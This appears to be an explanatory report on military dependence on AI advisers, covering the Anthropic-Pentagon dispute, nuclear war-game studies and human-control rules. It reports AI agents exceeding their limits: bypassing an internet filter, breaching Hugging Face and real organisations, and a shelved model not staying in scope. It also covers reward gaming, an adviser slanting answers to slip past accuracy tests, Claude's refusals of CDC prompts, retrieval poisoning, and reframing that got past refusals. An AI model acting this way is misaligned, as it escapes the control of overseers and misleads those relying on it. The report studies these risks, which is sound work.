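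Anthropic said it banned the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, and for mass domestic surveillance because it violated fundamental rights. It said that, as far as it knew, the bans had not affected any missions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that the bans covered broad areas of use. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Neither side disputes that he had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

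### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts either. A deployed model does not change by itself, though Michael had also warned of "drift". To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

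A second court, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in Washington, thought the risk lay in those new models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes how each version behaves and that the Pentagon could not go on using systems "trapped in amber". The court's evidence included prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Lin had noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

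The two courts' technical findings are compatible. A dispute with the supplier does not stop a model already on a classified network, but the model gradually falls behind newer ones, and opponents have longer to learn its weaknesses. Testing should reveal whether a new model often refuses ordinary work, but it is less likely to reveal rare refusals. If a model refuses one targeting request in 1,000, a test of 500 such requests has about a 61 per cent chance of producing no refusals.

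### Seven months to remove a model

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Air Force Times (2026), some deliberately delayed, and others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. They thought Claude was better than the alternatives.

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely. Unnamed sources in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* thought the military could be without an equally powerful tool on its classified networks for three months or longer. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months, Fine Day Radio reported. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another takes minutes,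 but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

By late August, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's software was gone, according to Michael (quoted in the Russian-language article *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена*, 2026). In early October, seven months after the designation and about a month after the original deadline, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude had been hard to remove because it was so deeply integrated into Maven, Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University said in the same BBC report, which Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

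The Pentagon finished removing the old model sooner than Saunders's estimate might suggest, but his estimate was for certifying replacements. No public figures compare how well staff worked before and after the change. The loss of supply was also unusually gentle, because the customer chose it and the supplier offered to help. If Claude had become unavailable in the first week of the war, staff would have had to manage with whatever else was ready. How an institution copes in that first week is a better measure of dependence, and this case provides almost no evidence about it.

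### Two rulings that both stand

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*).

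On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the cases involve different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority held requires no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", and found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI.

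The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If companies give in to this threat, the Pentagon will have suppliers that impose fewer restrictions. But some companies may decide not to sell to it at all, which would leave it dependent on fewer suppliers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s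 Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### When a developer withdraws its own model

A developer may also stop running a model because it no longer thinks the model is safe. In the same week as the D.C. Circuit's ruling, OpenAI announced a pause after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the wording covers more than training.

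Press reports treated the announcement as a halt to training, not a withdrawal of products, so it does not show that any soldier lost a tool. But ChatGPT Mil had joined the Pentagon's chatbot portal less than four weeks earlier, and parts of the military had been turning to OpenAI as they gave up Claude. A future pause could affect a model that a headquarters is using. The "all lawful uses" clause the Pentagon demands would offer little protection, because it covers what a customer may do with a model, not whether the developer considers the model safe to run.

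Armed forces ground aircraft when they find a dangerous fault, because losing the use of a squadron for a month is better than letting pilots crash. The same reasoning favours withdrawing a faulty language model. But grounding one type of aircraft leaves the others flying, whereas withdrawing a model may disrupt reading, summarising and planning at many headquarters at once.

### False data, planted text and decoys

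An opponent can also influence a system's advice without accessing the system itself. False records can mislead a model if they enter its training data or a database that it searches. A language model may follow instructions planted in a document because it processes its instructions and its source material in the same way. A decoy changes what a camera or other sensor records, so the software may label a dummy launcher as real.

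In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how little false text an attacker might need to mislead language models that search a database before answering. Adding five misleading texts per question to a database of millions made the models give the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The accurate texts offered little protection because the models read only the few passages that the search ranked highest. The models are now old, and the attacker had to be able to add texts to the database, which is much harder with a secret archive than with the open web.

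Chatbots have repeated Russian propaganda, though researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. A group of propaganda sites known as the Pravda network publishes millions of articles that few people read, and some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for chatbots. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found disinformation in only 5 per cent of the answers they tested. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited such sites when better sources were scarce.

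That is less reassuring for intelligence analysts, who often ask about obscure places and people, than for someone asking about a famous event. The AI system in the Chinese ship case drew partly on public sources. Nobody has suggested that an opponent planted anything in them, but if one had, the finished report might have looked just as official.

AI makes it easier for an opponent to rehearse a deception. An enemy can buy access to a commercial model and see what misleads it, which it cannot do with the particular analyst who will read a report. Deception worked on people long before AI. In 1999, Yugoslav forces fooled experienced NATO pilots with dummy tanks and bridges built to attract bombs. Even so, a person working with the AI may still catch a decoy that fools it.

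Changing supplier does little to reduce the risk of manipulation. Michael's memo described AI models in general as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Many users of one model

If officers all ask the same model to summarise a report, they may all get the same mistake, whereas if one officer misreads the report herself, her colleagues may still read it correctly. Everyone who uses GenAI.mil chooses from the same few chatbots, and NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Allies who use the same model could also mistake its repeated answer for independent confirmation.

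Intelligence agencies have given too much weight to agreement among governments that relied on the same human source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. His story spread to the American and British governments, and the US secretary of state presented it to the United Nations. The defector later admitted that he had made it up.

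Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Shi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two companies' models.

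Suppose two allies each ask a model a series of yes-or-no questions, and each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The probability that both are wrong on the same question is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors.

| The allies use | Correlation | Questions in 1,000 that both get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models with independent errors | 0 | 10 |
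| Two models with overlapping errors | 0.60 | 64 |
| One model, with the same evidence | 1 | 100 |

If the two allies' errors were independent, comparing their answers would expose 90 of the first ally's 100 mistakes, but at a correlation of 0.60 it would still expose 36.

There seems to be no public case of allied agencies making the same bad decision because they shared a language model. The closest documented event is a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. It reached a huge number of people at once, and OpenAI withdrew it for all of them within days. Allies can split the cost of testing a shared model, and repairing it can be easier than correcting a thousand officers' separate bad habits, but someone has to notice the fault first. A slight tendency to overestimate one country's missile forces would be much harder to spot than the flattery, which people noticed because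 it was embarrassing.

### An adviser that pursues its own ends

Developers train models partly by rewarding results they can score. A model may therefore learn to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend, or to finish a task by ignoring limits on how to do it. A military adviser model with this fault might recommend whatever plan the staff were likely to approve and leave out evidence against it.

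In 2026, developers reported several cases of AI agents exceeding their limits. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

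In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In this case, the tests stopped the release before customers came to rely on the model.

These incidents show that a capable model can pursue a goal beyond the limits its developers set, but they are only indirect evidence about AI systems that advise decision-makers. The agents in the hacking tests could run programs and reach other computers, which a system that only writes summaries cannot do. None of the incidents involved a model slanting its advice to a decision-maker. They are more relevant to projects such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, whose agents are meant to work inside intelligence and operational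 systems.

The Hugging Face case also suggests that a bad AI adviser might be hard to detect. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th. A misleading summary might be harder to detect than a break-in, which leaves a victim who complains and records that investigators can study, because a commander who made a poor decision based on the summary might never learn why it was poor.

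Ordinary accuracy tests could also miss a model that gives good advice on everything except whether staff should rely on AI more. Suppose only five of 1,000 test questions cover that subject. Slanting all five answers would lower the model's score by at most half a percentage point. If the model is right about 90 per cent of the time, chance alone typically moves its score on such a test by about one point.

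Human advisers also have their own aims. An officer may want a promotion, and a contractor may want to sell more software. Commanders know about these motives and can allow for them, for example by asking someone with a different interest. They have much less experience judging what a model might be pursuing. For now, sycophancy and error are better-documented dangers in advice than hidden aims, so a staff with limited time should worry about the first two before the third.

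### How this differs from relying on satellite navigation

Armed forces have depended on outside technology before. The US military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on an American one. Opponents can also jam GPS or send false signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, testified to Congress in 2024 that GPS-guided Excalibur shells hit their targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

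Loss of supply, deception and shared failure are therefore old problems. But the US military now relies on a private company for AI, whereas its own government runs GPS. GPS also does one narrow job, while a language model may read the reports, suggest the options and draft the order, so one fault can affect several stages of the same decision. The company may also replace the model every few months with a version that behaves differently, which GPS operators do not do.

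Mistakes in AI advice can also be much harder to find than errors in a GPS position. A navigator who doubts a GPS position can check it against a lighthouse or the depth of the water within minutes, but a headquarters that gets bad advice about an enemy's intentions may have nothing to check it against until the enemy acts.

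## Does AI advice make a crisis between armed states more dangerous?

Leaders who doubt the advice they get about a rival can sometimes wait to see what the rival does, but in a crisis between armed states, especially nuclear powers, they may feel that waiting is too dangerous. AI could make such a crisis safer by giving leaders more time to think, or more dangerous by giving both sides a reason to act first.

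### More time to think, or less

Suppose a country believes a rival could destroy its missile launchers within 30 minutes, and its staff needs 12 of those minutes to work out what is happening. Its leader then has 18 minutes to decide. If AI sorts the evidence in two minutes, she has 28.

Extra time can change a decision. In October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but after days of argument he chose a naval blockade. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers at 43 hours.

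AI could also suggest options that a hurried staff would overlook. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares how people and AI played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The AI council's recommendations covered nearly every angle, including evacuation and humanitarian aid, while the people concentrated on what seemed most pressing. A longer list may contain a way out that the people missed, though reading it takes up some of the leader's extra minutes.

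One argument against AI is that the rival can have it too. If the rival's software finds launchers fast enough that the rival could destroy them within ten minutes, the leader in the example has only eight minutes to decide, even with her own AI. She had more time when neither side used AI.

AI can't shorten the flight of an intercontinental missile, which takes about half an hour. It saves the most time when finding the target is the slow part, as in a hunt for mobile launchers. A country whose rival can't find its missile submarines has much less reason to hurry.

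Leaders may also hurry because they expect the other side to act quickly. Klare reports that during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper said AI helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That speed is an advantage against a weaker opponent, but when two nuclear powers both claim to have it, each has reason to prepare to act sooner. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that gaps in a state's intelligence about its rival's algorithms can make escalation more likely.

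The economist Thomas Schelling described how two states that both want peace can go to war because each fears a surprise attack. Suppose a leader puts the harm from being struck first at 100, the harm from striking first and suffering the reply at 60, and the harm if both sides wait at zero. Striking first is the less harmful choice only if she thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 per cent. If AI finds enough of the rival's launchers to cut the harm from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to fear that she will attack.

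No public evidence from a real crisis shows whether AI gives leaders more time or less. The effect probably depends on whether a country's forces could survive an attack, and on whether AI speeds up the analysis of evidence or the strike. Maven does both, and a rival can't easily tell which use matters more.

### Why most alarms of a nuclear attack would be false

Suppose a nuclear early-warning system assesses its data regularly, and an attack is under way in 1 of every 1,000,000 assessments. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 assessments when there is no attack. (These figures are invented.) In 100 million assessments, it would give about 99 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

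In general, if *b* is the share of assessments in which an attack is under way, *d* the share of attacks the system detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*bd* / [*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 14 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 11 years |
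| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 114 years |

If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, from the first row to the second, an alarm becomes nine times as likely to be real, so officers have good reason to trust the system more. But 91 per cent of alarms are still false. After five years with the improved system, an officer has about a two in three chance of never having seen a false alarm, so she may find it hard to believe that the first alarm she sees is probably false.

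A system that gives fewer false alarms could increase the danger if officers are more likely to believe each one. If the old system gives 100 false alarms and officers believe 1 per cent of them, they believe one. If the new system gives ten over the same period and officers believe 20 per cent, they believe two.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If such a radar system is as accurate as the first system and both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 to 99 per cent. But if the radar system repeats half of the first system's false alarms, perhaps because the same AI model interprets both sets of data, 98 per cent of the attacks that both systems report are false alarms.

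The officer's view of the political situation matters just as much. In a crisis, she may reasonably think an attack is more likely than usual. If the chance of an attack before the alarm is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000,000, an alarm from the original system is 91 per cent likely to be real. An AI system that only summarises foreign news could therefore change how she reads a missile warning. If it exaggerates the threat, she could become almost certain of an attack that isn't happening.

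### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that tensions were high and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. The satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more, but Petrov judged that the alarm was false.

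His main reason was that a real American attack would be massive, and five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite technology, according to Physics Today, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches. Programmers then rewrote the software to better filter out such reflections, Russia Matters reports.

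Petrov used knowledge of how wars start, which the satellite data did not contain. In the invented example, an alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being real. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms look that small, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. A lack of radar detections could lower it further, but only after a few minutes, because the radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. His judgement therefore depended partly on having time to wait.

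Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In the popular version, which Keating repeats, he took the risk of not alerting his superiors. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, writes on his website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022) that Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors and told them it was false.

Podvig praises Petrov's judgement but doubts that he prevented a nuclear war. People who believe he did assume that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles as soon as its warning system detected an attack, a policy known as launch on warning. Podvig argues that people wrongly assume Soviet policy matched American policy. He has also said that the system automatically passed alerts to higher command centres, so Petrov could not have stopped this alert.

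Petrov's case shows that a person can recognise a false alarm by using knowledge that a machine lacks. It can't show how often people do so, or what another officer would have done. Petrov also had reason to distrust a system with known weaknesses, whereas an officer whose AI system had made no mistakes for ten years might have believed the alarm. The case also doesn't prove that software must fail in this way, since programmers could design a modern system to account for the likelihood that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles.

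### Language models in war games

Researchers can't study AI advice in real nuclear crises, so they have put language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

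All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario, but nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of actions by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

The researchers' measure of escalation gave much more weight to aggression than to restraint. A violent but non-nuclear action added 28 points to a country's score, and a peaceful gesture subtracted two. A country could therefore make 13 peaceful gestures for every attack and still count as escalating. That weighting is defensible because an apology doesn't undo an air strike, but it means a rising score doesn't show that most of a model's actions were hostile.

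That experiment had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how three OpenAI models and 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less than the oldest did.

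Payne says this study showed that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but two of the models also chose more often to let an AI weapon select its targets. Unexpectedly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. This may be because the first priority was to protect American lives.

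### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

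At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones intended for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. When one side made nuclear threats or strikes, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In the main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. However, some of the paper's footnotes say the model chose all-out war itself.

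GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline, which is the most relevant result for real crises. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent. Testing it only without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it was. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

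The rules may have contributed to the high rate of nuclear use. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. No humans played, so the games can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that the goals of AI-run countries affected whether a dispute escalated. They gave two such countries a border dispute and let them set their own goals and describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. The countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed.

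League and Dawson suggest that a game's objective, rather than the nature of the models, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Even if the objective is the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because a real commander also gives an AI adviser a goal. A staff that asks how to win may get much more dangerous advice than one that asks how to end the crisis.

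### When the model advises instead of leading

A more recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to decision support by asking models what a country should do. It put questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, to eight models from American and Chinese developers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers.

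The models often gave different answers to the same question. Asked five times, with the options in a different order each time, they gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, their answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This inconsistency could let an officer in a headquarters pick the answer she wants. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking it five times gives her a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. If she shows her commander only that answer, he won't know about the other four.

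Small changes in a question can also affect the advice. The models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be appropriate because the two countries have different forces and policies. A difference caused by the language of the question is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

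The same experiment showed that reframing a question can get around a model's refusal. Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

None of these results shows that an AI adviser would make a human leader more aggressive. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks (2026) that games between models reveal little about a nuclear conflict that people control. Even advice that looks aggressive could restrain a leader who is more aggressive.

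Suppose an adviser recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises, and a leader adopts its answer a third of the time. If she would have made such a threat in 5 per cent of crises on her own, the advice raises her rate to 10 per cent, but if she would have done so in 30 per cent, it lowers her rate to about 27 per cent. Jensen and colleagues did not ask any people the same questions, so their figures can't show whether the advice is more likely to raise the rate or lower it.

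A better test would randomly give some human teams an AI adviser and compare their decisions with those of teams without one. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental war games for studying how AI decision support might affect nuclear crises. Until researchers run enough of them, games between models are most useful for finding faults, such as advice that changes under a deadline or when someone repeats the question, before an armed force buys a system. The exact rates in these studies may already be out of date because developers have since released newer models.

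### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of this commitment by August 2026: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

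These promises rule out automating nuclear threats, which a state might find tempting. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make such threats more credible because they reduce human control, and with it the chance that a leader will lose her nerve.

A promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons still allows AI to interpret sensor data, estimate a rival's intentions and draft options. The US went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. Even that allows AI to prepare the information if a person handles it before it reaches the president. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but it doesn't bind states.

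There are practical reasons to keep the promises narrow. Early-warning systems have relied on computers since the Cold War and produce more data than people could process by hand. It is also hard to say where a ban on AI analysis would begin, because the same language model might summarise newspapers for an embassy and intelligence for a nuclear command.

Checking compliance would be harder still. A state that let its rival inspect its warning software might also show the rival how to fool it. Inspection might not settle much anyway, because there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A promise to leave the launch decision to humans is also hard to verify, but leaders have their own reason to keep it, since few would want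 a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval.

A president could therefore keep the promise and still launch because of an AI error. If an AI summary exaggerated the threat and led the president to believe a false alarm, the order to launch would be a human decision.

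## Does requiring a human decision keep people in control?

The strike on the school in Minab met the basic requirement of most rules on military AI, because people reviewed and approved the target. A rule can make sure that somebody approves each strike, but it is much harder to make sure that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) Anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Two under secretaries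 and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any autonomous weapon that doesn't fall under one of four exceptions.

The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, pointed out in Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out. It also doesn't specify how much judgement is "appropriate". Kahn defends this wording because it covers every kind of system and keeps people responsible even when a machine does the work. But an officer can't tell from it whether 20 seconds per target is enough.

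The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. It calls on states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly.

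A UN group of government experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. A 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, not software that gives an officer a list to approve. Diplomats held wider UN talks on military AI in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those talks, starts with decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians.

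Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these texts. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act counts software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk, so ambulance dispatchers will have these protections once the duties take effect. An officer using AI to approve an air strike will not, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

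### Weapons, but not the software that picks targets

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that Directive 3000.09 leaves out the systems that now shape many decisions to use force. It doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected such software because they assume it preserves human judgement.

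Under the directive's definitions, a weapon that finds possible targets and shows them to its operator is semi-autonomous and therefore covered. Oddly, a program at headquarters that finds targets in satellite images is not covered, because it isn't a weapon, even if the staff then send a missile to the place it recommended. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the whole chain of software as a weapon system.

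Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead extend the directive to cover decision support. They want a named person held accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, and they want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. They would also require legal reviews and readable records of the system's reasoning, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

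Careful review would use up much of the labour that AI saves. Suppose each target goes through four stages, with a ten-minute review at each. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 84 people. A targeting cell of 20, like the one the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, would need more than four shifts. But 84 people is a small fraction of the 2,000 or more who staffed the equivalent cell in 2003, so the proposal would slow AI-assisted targeting without making it pointless.

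Decision support is still subject to rules in the meantime. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software the staff used, and a 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how well ten AI projects followed them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

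Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are. Some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But the memo is only guidance, so teams don't have to follow it.

### The overdue revision and the defence bill

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Two weeks after that date, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version as the rule.

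A new version of the directive might not close the gap. Trump's order calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but its passage on the directive doesn't mention decision support. The revision could also loosen existing limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's earlier order requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would reassess its own restraints.

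The House version of the 2027 defence bill proposes a more direct remedy. It would make the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this includes planning operations and developing targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine it would be a "big change", because conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check each other's work, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight, but worries that Congress will be slow to relax restrictions as the technology improves.

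The Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require that commanders or operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that this means being able to supervise and stop the use of force, ensure that it is legal, and understand the situation in which the weapon operates. Personnel would also learn how to question and override AI output. But the article criticises the Senate proposals for not specifying how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

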